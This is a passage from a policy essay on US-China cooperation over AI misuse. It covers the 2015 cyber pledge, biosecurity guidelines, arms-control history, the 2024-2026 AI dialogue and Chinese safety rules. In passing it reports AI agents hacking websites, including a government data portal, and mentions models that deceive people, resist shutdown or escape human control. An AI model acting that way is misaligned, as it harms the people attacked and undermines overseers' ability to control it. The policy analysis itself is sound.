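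American and Chinese weapons laboratories began similar contacts in the 1990s, but these ended after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. Scientists in the two countries therefore have less experience sharing sensitive safety work than American and Soviet scientists had by the end of the Cold War, partly because of a decision made in Washington.

### The 2015 pledge against commercial hacking

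The closest precedent for a US-China agreement on cyber misuse dates from September 2015, when Xi visited President Barack Obama in Washington. The two governments promised not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" meant to give companies a competitive advantage. *Xi Jinping's Economic Cybersecurity Agreement with Barack Obama* (Chen and Lim, 2015) describes this as the first such promise between them.

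The promise was narrowly worded. It covered theft for commercial gain but not spying for national security, which both countries continued. The Council on Foreign Relations recalls that after hackers stole US government personnel files, US intelligence chief James Clapper said he "kind of salutes" China for it. The word "knowingly" also let either government blame contractors or freelance hackers. Some thefts served both commercial and national security purposes, since a design for a navigation system can help a navy as well as a manufacturer.

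The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) includes a related principle under technology trade, that states should not misappropriate trade secrets to benefit their companies. Because the wording applied to both countries, China could promise not to steal trade secrets without admitting that it had done so, which it had always denied. The United States maintained that it did not steal secrets for American firms, so it gave up little except the sanctions it had been preparing.

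Those sanctions were a serious threat. In May 2014 US prosecutors had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies, including U.S. Steel and Westinghouse. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers and those who profit from their work, and in the weeks before Xi's visit, officials told reporters they might use them against China. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* quotes Obama calling the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop". The two governments also agreed to respond promptly to each other's requests for help with malicious hacking and to review those responses in high-level talks twice a year, but they appointed no inspectors to look for theft.

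Private security companies supplied much of the public evidence. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) tracked 72 groups of hackers that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It found 262 successful break-ins from early 2013 onwards, 182 of them at American organisations. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives some of the monthly counts:

| Month | Break-ins |
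|---|---|
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| July 2015 | 40 |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

The count had fallen by more than 40% before the summit. Fortune (2016) reports that the steepest drop came in the summer just before the pledge. FireEye suspected that Chinese officials might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. It concluded that the agreement was part of a longer change, not a turning point. Lawfare, a national security law website, published a more favourable reading of the same study, saying that theft of American intellectual property fell rapidly to almost nothing after the agreement.

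The figures cannot settle this, partly because they record break-ins and not thefts. They must also count a long break-in once for each month it lasted, since 262 break-ins could not otherwise produce such high monthly totals. Victims often take months to discover an intruder, so the figures for the latest months are probably too low. A sceptic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor objected that FireEye's sample was too small to show a rise or a fall. FireEye could see mainly its own customers' networks, and it was most likely to miss the most careful hackers.

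If the fall was real, pressure is one plausible cause. The fall began in mid-2014, soon after the charges against the five officers. Kevin Mandia, then FireEye's chief executive, attributed it to those charges, the threat of sanctions and embarrassment over a 2013 report that exposed a Chinese military hacking unit. His own firm, Mandiant, had written that report, so he had some interest in believing it had an effect.

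Xi also had his own reasons to rein in the hackers. He was centralising the armed forces and punishing officials who used state resources for private gain, and he may not have known everything that military hackers were doing. On this view, set out in another Lawfare article, American exposure helped Xi do what he already wanted to do, and the result was closer to cooperation than to coercion. The military reorganisation could also have interrupted hacking for a while even if nobody had decided to stop it.

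Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 hacking groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One group kept using the same tools against chemical companies, while another seemed to stop attacking American organisations and moved on to targets in Taiwan, India and Japan. FireEye doubted that the Chinese state directed all the groups equally. A leader's signature did not guarantee that subordinates would obey, as with Gorbachev and the Soviet military.

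By late 2018 US officials were openly accusing China of breaking the pledge. That December, prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing data from dozens of companies on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, partly by breaking into the firms that managed those companies' computer systems. Prosecutors said those break-ins began in 2014. If the charges are right, these hackers kept working throughout the period when FireEye's count fell. China denied the accusation, and the men have not stood trial.

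The pledge most likely reduced some hacking for a year or two, largely because of the threat of sanctions. That threat had weakened by 2018. The Trump administration had already put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly to punish technology theft, so China could no longer expect to avoid penalties by hacking less.

The method is encouraging for AI because the two governments agreed on a narrow ban that neither had to admit to breaking and that outsiders could partly check. *Lawfare*'s more favourable article argues that published evidence of compliance can encourage a government to comply. However, a ban on helping criminals to hack would have the same gaps that the word "knowingly" creates, because a government could say that a gang or a careless company had acted alone.

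### The Tianjin Guidelines and DNA orders

In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed a model code of conduct for scientists to the members of the Biological Weapons Convention. Tianjin University later developed the idea with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a worldwide network of science academies. They published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in July 2021.

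Under the ten guidelines, scientists and their institutions should obey the law, consider how others might misuse their work, train staff, and weigh the risks before publishing results. The guidelines remain voluntary in 2026, with no inspectors or penalties. American and Chinese experts agreed on the text when relations between their governments were very poor, which shows that agreement on principles is possible. But the Chinese government has to do so little under the guidelines that its support for them is weak evidence of how it would respond to a more demanding safeguard.

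Screening DNA orders places a greater burden on companies, which have to pay for the checks and sometimes turn customers away. BGI and GenScript, two large suppliers with operations in China, have joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen their orders. Membership is voluntary, so a buyer with bad intentions can try a firm outside the consortium. A legal requirement for every supplier to screen would matter more than the largest firms' promises, but it is unclear whether Chinese law now imposes one.

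Suspicion complicates even this work. In 2022 the Pentagon put BGI Genomics on its list of Chinese military companies. An American biosecurity official could therefore want the company's help in stopping a terrorist while another department tries to keep it out of American laboratories.

### The suspensions of August 2022

A government can stop cooperating without breaking any agreement. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation in several other areas, including climate change and illegal drugs. Only the military talks, which were meant to prevent a clash, had anything to do with Taiwan's status.

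Climate talks resumed after Xi met President Joe Biden that November, but military contacts took longer. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which cites the South China Morning Post, reports that a hotline was suspended, that the two countries agreed in November 2023 to reopen it, and that it saw only limited use afterwards. In November 2026, the two defence ministries were still discussing practical ways to communicate in a crisis.

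This suggests that the incident channel on AI may fail when it is needed. A crisis over Taiwan is one of the times when each government would most need to know whether a cyberattack came from the other side or from a gang, but it is also when Beijing is most likely to stop answering. Safeguards that each country runs for itself should hold up better. China kept its own climate policies when it suspended the talks, and a Chinese rule on DNA screening would not depend on contact between the governments.

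China also has reason to doubt that the United States would stay in an agreement. The United States left the Open Skies Treaty in 2020 and has twice announced its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. A Chinese official estimating *p*, the chance that the other side will cooperate, would have to consider that the next American election could change US policy.

### Why China distrusts arms control

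In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led US policy towards China on AI under Biden, makes the strongest historical case against expecting good faith from China. He argues that China has long refused substantive arms-control agreements with the United States and has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Anyone who believes this will see a proposed limit on Chinese AI as a trap, however the Americans frame it.

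China also has older reasons to distrust treaties written by stronger powers. After defeating China in the First Opium War, Britain imposed the Treaty of Nanjing in 1842, which gave it Hong Kong and opened Chinese ports to its traders. Other powers extracted similar terms, and Chinese schoolchildren still learn about these "unequal treaties". Chinese leaders have extended this distrust to agreements on nuclear weapons. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, Beijing denounced the treaty as a fraud designed to preserve their monopoly. China was then preparing its first test, which it carried out the next year.

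But history may not be the main reason. China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and a weaker power has good reason to refuse any limit that would keep it behind. If so, China's attitude to AI limits could change as it catches up. McGuire, by contrast, thinks China would accept limits only if the American lead became so large that China feared American AI and expected Washington to detect and punish cheating.

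McGuire also thinks that China lacks an experience like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which made American and Soviet leaders feel responsible for preventing a catastrophe. The hotline and the test ban followed within nine months. But the superpowers had already signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent and let each side inspect the other's bases. And the crisis did not stop Soviet leaders from expanding their biological weapons programme nine years later, which suggests that a shared scare may lead governments to negotiate without making them honest.

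The 2015 pledge supports McGuire in part, since Beijing made it under threat of sanctions. But China could avoid those sanctions by curbing the hacking. McGuire wants to tighten export controls while talks continue and keep them off the agenda, so China could not get them lifted by adopting a safeguard. Such pressure might widen the American lead, but it would not give China the same incentive to cooperate.

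### The commitments China has kept

McGuire gives no examples to support his claim about China's poor record, although some exist. In the early 1990s, Washington penalised Chinese firms for supplying missile technology to Pakistan after Beijing had promised to follow international export guidelines. Other parts of China's record are better.

The 2015 document that contained the principle on trade secrets also committed China and the United States to nearly complete bans on importing and exporting ivory, and to timely steps to halt the trade at home. China closed its legal ivory market by the end of 2017. Smuggling continued, but the licensed workshops and shops shut. China kept this promise more clearly than the one on trade secrets. Ivory had no military value, and anyone could check that the shops had closed by visiting them.

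China has also accepted some limits on weapons. It announced a halt to nuclear tests in 1996 and has not openly tested since, although US officials have accused it of small secret tests. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China joined in 1997, it declared former production sites and destroyed them under international inspection. The United States still questions whether its declarations were complete. In 2024, Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but this commitment is harder to assess because outsiders cannot check it.

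The most instructive case is the ban on CFC-11, a chemical used in insulating foam. China agreed to stop making it under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should. Scientists then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the unexpected emissions to eastern China, where some factories were apparently still using the cheap banned chemical. Chinese officials at first disputed the scale of the problem, but stepped up inspections and closed illegal producers. By 2019 emissions from the region had dropped sharply.

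The cheats in this case were companies, and Beijing could act against them without losing any military advantage or admitting that it had broken its word. Foreign scientists could also detect the cheating without entering China.

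## US-China talks since 2024 and what they show

Official US-China talks on AI began in May 2024. They have produced a shared position on nuclear weapons, a regular dialogue and a plan for an incident channel, but they have not yet required either government to give up anything as concrete as a banned gas. The two governments have often described the same meeting differently, so it matters whether both confirmed a result or only one announced it.

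### From Geneva to Shenzhen

For the first meeting, in Geneva, the US sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) calls this a mismatch. The Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme dangers of AI, while the Chinese wanted relief from export controls, US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

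The Chinese account partly confirms this. *Пекин и Вашингтон проведоха среща по въпросите на ИИ в Женева*, a summary of a Chinese radio report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, describes constructive exchanges on technological risks and global governance, but also a Chinese objection to American restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement.

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made this conditional on the other's behaviour. Each already favoured the policy for his own reasons, so their officials only had to negotiate when and how to announce it.

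The official dialogue on AI resumed only in 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander think the turning point came that April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. After President Trump visited Xi in Beijing in mid-May, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The South China Morning Post reports that on May 19 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed there would be an official dialogue on AI. A dialogue is a much looser commitment than the protocol Bessent described.

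In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led a session on AI alongside trade talks. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", to hold the next exchange in November and to establish the incident channel. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists these agreements as a single item.

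The White House published nearly the same wording but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use it. Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording" but kept using "AI", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

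Neither government specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what a warning should contain, as Berkowitz (2026) promptly noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that both sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel was still not operating six days later. Communication still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which cites Reuters.

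Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The White House had not released its own account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* shortly afterwards, but Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

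| Meeting | What both governments confirmed | What only one side reported |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | That they had discussed AI risks | Each side's complaints about the other |
| Peru, November 2024 | Humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | An official dialogue on AI | US: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | The dialogue, another exchange in November and an incident channel | US: China's agreement to say "super intelligence" |
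| Shenzhen, November 2026 | A general wish to cooperate on AI safety | US: "joint guardrails", and humans in military decisions |

### What the agreements leave out

The wording on AI agreed at these meetings does not appear to mention biological weapons or hacking. Bessent's protocol came closest. Three people briefed on the preparations for Shenzhen told Reuters that officials also planned to discuss how to manage misuse.

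The United States and China were among the nearly thirty governments that adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023, before their talks began. The declaration names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern but imposes no duties. The two countries thus accepted three years ago that they shared the problem, but they have not yet agreed in writing on any joint action to address it.

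It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. The Taiwanese news site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for November 27. Three days before that date, a caption to *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, still described the session as planned for November. The Korea Times took the promised "exchange" to mean the meeting between Trump and Xi. On that reading, Washington could claim to have kept the promise in Shenzhen even if the officials never met.

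玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out what Beijing might want from the session. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* cites someone involved in the Chinese negotiations, who said the September talks were too short to settle details. It suggests that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report one. Consequences for failing to report would go beyond what Washington has offered in public, since Bessent has spoken only of a way to alert each other. But the government can later disown an idea floated by an official account, and this one concentrates on models that escape human control, with little about criminals who misuse them.

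### Washington's reluctance

Washington has been at least as wary of commitments as Beijing. In September Trump said, "I'm not looking to open it up," and rejected "putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By "it" he may have meant American technology or the question of new limits, but neither reading suggests he was eager to share. He had also written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Xi told him that day that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, as The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026) reports. Xi's statement was vague, but it did not call for leaving AI as it is.

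At the Shenzhen summit, Trump declared that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He sounded a little more open afterwards, when he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". At the White House, he said of the contest that "whoever wins SI wins".

Bessent's interview with CNBC shows how the same official can hold both views. In *Bessent*, Frudd (2026) quotes him as saying that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models", which he called dangerous. The claim is wrong, because OpenAI, an American company, had already acknowledged that its own agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, as The Straits Times notes. Bessent has a point about Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once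 they are released. But he concluded that American labs must stay ahead, whereas someone who held the humanity-wide framing would conclude that Chinese developers need better safeguards and that Washington should help bring them about.

Access to the strongest American models is even narrower. By July, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own systems, had grown to 150 members in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. In June the US government restricted foreign access to both Mythos and Fable, a related model with safeguards. It later lifted the order for Fable but kept the newer Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users. MacCarthy and Schonander, who report these events, advise leaving Chinese access off the agenda because they believe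 no American politician could defend it.

Washington also tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit. A rule announced on November 16 requires licences to ship advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips in foreign data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that it took effect that Thursday, the day the two presidents met, and that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

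The same week, the State Department announced a declaration with nine partners, including Britain, Japan and India, to protect the supply chains behind AI. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Asked about the declaration, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups. China was outside the group, so this appeal to humanity plainly served its national interest.

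Trump nevertheless held back some tougher limits on chips. Days after Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain chips, reporters asked Trump about divisions in his administration over China. He answered that nobody would want to "insult China just before you get there". This suggests that Trump mixes chip policy with diplomacy, as Americans often accuse Beijing of doing.

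Trump may also find it hard to keep any promise he makes. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver on his promises. The trade truce between the two countries expires on January 10, 2027.

### Does Beijing want safety or chips?

McGuire, the former Biden official who doubts China's record on arms control, writes that a biological weapon made with AI by a non-state actor could be catastrophic for both the United States and China, and that reducing this risk will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry more about falling further behind in AI than about terrorists, and that they see safety talks as a way to obtain technology. His main evidence is the Geneva talks. He adds that nobody could verify an agreement anyway.

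McGuire considers three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could relax its chip controls and hope for goodwill in return. It could wait for a frightening accident, an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Or it could widen its lead, which he prefers. He puts that lead at eight months and estimates that much stricter controls could stretch it to eighteen or even twenty-four, because China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. He expects that China would accept limits on both countries' AI if it were that far behind.

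The Geneva talks fit his account, but they also fit others. A government can want chips and also fear terrorists, and its diplomats will naturally raise their biggest grievance first. Stronger evidence for his account would be Beijing refusing to discuss safety until it got chips, which it did not do in 2026. China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel in September without any announced concession on chips, and Xi received Trump warmly three days after the new controls.

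That is weak evidence against the strongest version of McGuire's argument. Beijing gives up almost nothing by keeping the channel open, and the September summit also brought China a deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Xi also had an obvious reason to be warm toward Trump. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was its best option for doing so. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the whole visit in much the same way. Beijing may have stayed in the safety talks partly to keep Trump friendly about chips, which is close to what McGuire predicted.

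McGuire's remedy also has a weakness, because it requires Washington to accept limits on American AI when its lead is longest and it has the least reason to accept them. A president who believes the winner takes everything would be more likely to press on. Still, stricter controls might do some good even if Beijing never changed its mind. If they delayed the next strong Chinese open-weight model by a year, hospitals everywhere would have another year to fix their software.

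He is also too sweeping about verification. Foreign inspectors could hardly confirm what a Chinese company does inside its own data centres, but anyone can download the model weights it publishes and check whether the model still helps users break into computer systems, much as foreign scientists detected CFC-11 emissions from outside China.

Scott Singer's article, published on the eve of the Beijing summit, addresses the same doubts without naming McGuire. Singer agrees that Geneva failed and rejects any "chips for safety" bargain, in which Washington would ease its controls in return for Chinese promises. He also thinks a general truce in the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. But he disagrees with McGuire about how far China has moved since 2024. His main example is the Shanghai AI Lab, which has built its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said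 the results were similar to his company's. Singer concludes that the two countries can now discuss how to test models for the worst kinds of misuse, which was impossible in Geneva.

The example shows that China has people who could take part in such a conversation. It is weaker evidence on whether the government will send them. In September Beijing sent a vice-premier who handles trade, not a tester from Shanghai. The American side was no more technical, since Bessent runs the Treasury. The mismatch that spoiled the Geneva talks has gone, partly because Washington has also put a politician in charge.

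### The case for a modest exchange

MacCarthy and Schonander would lower expectations further. They want specialists from the two governments to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions or signing an agreement. Their first list of subjects covers help with cyberattacks and with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, as well as errors that could cause disasters in critical infrastructure. They call this process "parallel", a word borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, meaning that each government would adopt whatever it found useful for its own reasons, without waiting for the other. They model the proposal on the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

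MacCarthy and Schonander present McGuire as wanting the dialogue to aim at limits on both countries' AI. This is unfair to him, because he mentions such limits mainly to argue that China will not accept them yet, and he writes that Trump's goal in Beijing should not be an agreement at all. Their criticism applies better to Paul Triolo, a technology analyst they also discuss. Triolo hopes the two governments could define red lines on AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, model theft and use by non-state actors. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks too much for now.

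A parallel exchange suits safeguards that a country would want even if it acted alone, such as DNA screening and faster software repair. It does much less for safeguards that protect everyone only as well as the least strict country applies them. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press China to restrict open-weight models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its companies and because the US government encourages such models at home. They suggest discussing how to make the models safer instead, which they admit is an unsolved technical problem. Their caution is probably realistic, but it means the exchange would not cover restrictions on open-weight models, the safeguard that matters most to the hospitals in the earlier example.

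McGuire, Singer, and MacCarthy and Schonander all agree that safety talks should stay separate from chip controls. According to udn, however, officials prepared the November session within the framework of the trade talks, under Bessent and He, who also negotiate tariffs. Both men can reach their presidents quickly, which would help in an emergency, but they will find it difficult to discuss a dangerous model one day and chip exports the next without linking the two.

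### What Chinese statements are worth

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects Chinese statements since 2017 in favour of cooperation. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligent AI. In July 2026 Xi called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to "prevent abuses and malicious use" and to keep AI under human control. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in 2025 that reckless competition would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations compared AI to a runaway horse and said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

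The memo gathers encouraging statements, as its title indicates, so it cannot show how typical they are. It also mixes statements by officials and scientists. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has signed a public call to pause large AI experiments, but his signature does not commit the government. Nearly all the officials addressed foreign audiences and proposed global rules, usually under the United Nations. Such speeches require no sacrifice from China and help its image as a responsible power.

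The statements deserve more weight than that for two reasons. They have stayed much the same for years and under two American presidents, so Beijing did not invent them for one summit. Some of the concern also appears in documents written for Chinese companies, which Beijing would have little reason to warn if it only wanted to impress foreigners. One example is a September 2026 framework from the country's main AI standards body, which covers models that deceive people or resist shutdown.

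Scholars at Tsinghua University have been more specific than the officials. Xiao Qian's proposed flaw-reporting system and list of AI-enabled attacks to rule out would both require concessions from China. Xue Lan, who appeared with Senator Sanders in Washington, complained that existing agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be. He also helps to lead China's AI safety institute, founded in February 2025, which suggests that Beijing at least tolerates his views. No Chinese official is known to have adopted Xiao's list, so for now her proposals show what an informed Chinese expert thinks possible rather than what the government would sign.

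Each side suspects the other of engaging in the talks for show. Chinese experts can point out that the American administration has announced guardrails on television but has not put any of them in writing.

### Shared criminals or runaway machines

Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, tried to find out which arguments Chinese specialists take seriously. He attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and spoke with people from AI companies and others close to the regulators. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he concluded that proposals about AI escaping human control were unlikely to get far, but that proposals to stop cyber, biological and chemical misuse by bad actors who threaten both countries "may prove more viable".

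His explanation is that Chinese regulators mostly understand "safety" as control of information, which includes keeping politically sensitive material out of a model's answers. The companies treat safety as obeying those rules. Few of the people he met worried about humans losing control of AI. Criminal use of AI is a more familiar problem, and a government can promise to fight crime without accepting that its own companies' products are dangerous.

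The finding needs some care because Graylin relied on private conversations at one conference and does not name the people or say how many there were. He also found fairly little attention to biological and chemical misuse, so although this argument was received better, it was not necessarily received warmly. The finding also fits poorly with the official record, in which Xi speaks about human control at every summit and hardly ever mentions criminals.

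At least two explanations would reconcile them. "Human control" may appeal to Xi because it commits him to little, since no government says it wants machines that humans can't control. Or opinion may have shifted after July. In the following months OpenAI disclosed a series of incidents with its agents, and the Chinese account that set out an agenda for November dealt mostly with models that escape. If so, Graylin's advice may already be a little out of date, though it remains good advice for anyone concerned about misuse.

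US-China cooperation against ordinary crime gives his view some support. The September outcomes include joint work against illegal drugs that led to dozens of arrests in China and the United States. In Shenzhen, Xi also praised progress against telephone and online fraud. Neither effort required a treaty or an appeal to the fate of humankind, and both produced results that each government could show its own public. The comparison is imperfect because both governments have a use for hackers but not for fraudsters.

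Graylin also asked what Beijing wanted in return. The most frequent request was for Washington to take Chinese firms such as Alibaba and Tencent off its sanctions and risk lists, followed by access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. McGuire could fairly cite these requests as support. Several people told Graylin that chip controls make AI less safe, because companies short of computing power spend less of it on testing. That may be true, but companies short of chips would have reason to say so either way. Graylin accepts that sceptics are right about Beijing's motives but thinks they draw the wrong conclusion, because an arrangement can serve China's interests and still leave everyone better informed. He suggests removing a few less sensitive firms from the lists as a trial, and agreeing on a shared vocabulary for incidents and a set of tests that both countries recognise.

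The people Graylin met were willing to cooperate but repeatedly expressed doubt that the United States would honour an agreement. This would leave both governments in an assurance game where doubt about the other side blocks cooperation.

### Which framing produced the agreements

Trump and Xi reached agreement without a common framing. In September, Trump talked about American leadership and Xi about the well-being of the people. Their officials then wrote a sentence about "risks and benefits" so vague that neither leader had to give up his own account of what AI safety is for. The two sides could not even agree on a name for the technology.

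Events probably mattered more than language. Talks resumed after Mythos showed how quickly an AI model could find flaws in the software that banks and hospitals rely on. Both governments then had a selfish reason to talk, which fits the middle position that Greminger defends. The protocol that Bessent announced in May fits it too, since it named a shared enemy and didn't require either country to trust the other. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons also rested on self-interest, because neither leader wanted to let a machine decide whether to use them.

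National confidence may also have helped. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that Trump's belief in an American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve talks. If Chan is right, the national framing made cooperation easier in this case because the US believed it was ahead, and the effect could disappear if a Chinese model caught up. McGuire hopes that a long American lead will persuade China to negotiate, but so far the lead seems to have made the US more willing to talk.

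None of this refutes Sears, who judged great powers by whether they reduced a danger. The incident channel was not working in mid-November, so it had not reduced one. The humanity-wide framing has not really been tested either. Xi and his diplomats use its vocabulary, but they have not offered to restrict a Chinese model to protect people abroad, and Trump has not asked them to.

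## Safeguards in Chinese rules and models

The Chinese government can impose safeguards on Chinese AI companies without an agreement with the United States. Its rules, and the safeguards companies adopt voluntarily, are therefore better evidence of how much the government cares about misuse than anything its diplomats say at a summit.

Debates about Chinese models often conflate three questions: whether a model can break into a hospital's network, whether it refuses when someone asks it to, and whether the refusals survive once the weights are public and a gang can retrain its own copy. A weak model may do little harm even if it never refuses, while a strong model that refuses reliably may become dangerous within days of its weights being published. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, separates the first two questions. A model that reasons like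 a trained chemist will understand explosives, whether or not it agrees to discuss them with a terrorist. The journal adds that nobody appears to be planning to measure systematically how leading models respond to a user who asks for help with an attack. Published tests of Chinese models also reveal more about ability than about refusals.

### What the rules require

The fullest official account of AI risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which the standards committee TC260 released on September 14, 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guided the committee's work, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

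TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that an attacker can now run a complex hacking operation by giving instructions in ordinary language, and could even build and spread self-directed cyberweapons. It expects defences based on fixed rules and known samples to fail. It also concedes the main criticism of open-weight models, that users can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards and the developer cannot then repair every copy. In the same passage, it criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards.

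TC260 also calls AI innovation the "first priority", and its list of supply-chain risks includes the use of export controls to cut countries off from chips and software. Chinese diplomats made the same complaint in Geneva in 2024. McGuire could cite the TC260 entry as more evidence that Beijing mixes safety with the dispute over chips, though it is one item in a long list of risks.

The Carnegie Endowment describes the 2025 version of the framework as a significant evolution, partly because of its attention to the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The regulator has also flagged the combination of AI and biology as a risk, according to a September 2026 headline in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore. Other parts of the government have been slower. According to *AI Safety in China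 #24*, China's 2025 white paper on arms control mentions AI and dual-use chemicals, but no other way AI could help someone make CBRN weapons or hack.

The framework is non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that the CAC has not rushed to write new binding law and keeps its influence through TC260's annual updates. A recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI, but *AI Safety in China #23* finds that the revision creates no new duties for AI developers and does not address the use of AI in cyberattacks. *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the first national standards on AI security, which TC260 completed in 2025, focus on current harms.

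Regulators do enforce other rules. Since 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to assess its security and file the model with the CAC. TC260's 2024 technical requirements for these assessments set a minimum refusal rate of 95% on a bank of questions the model should not answer, mainly about political content and discrimination. Chinese developers therefore know how to train and test refusals, and they do so when access to their home market depends on it. Geopolitechs found that in May 2026 people in the industry were still mostly occupied with chip restrictions, filing and content rules.

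Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, explains that Chinese regulation has so far mainly covered public online services inside the country. Companies treated the model weights they posted on international platforms as research tools. A gang abroad could download those weights and use them to attack a hospital, and neither the gang nor the patients would be users of the regulated service. China's binding rules therefore follow the national framing, whatever its leaders say about humanity.

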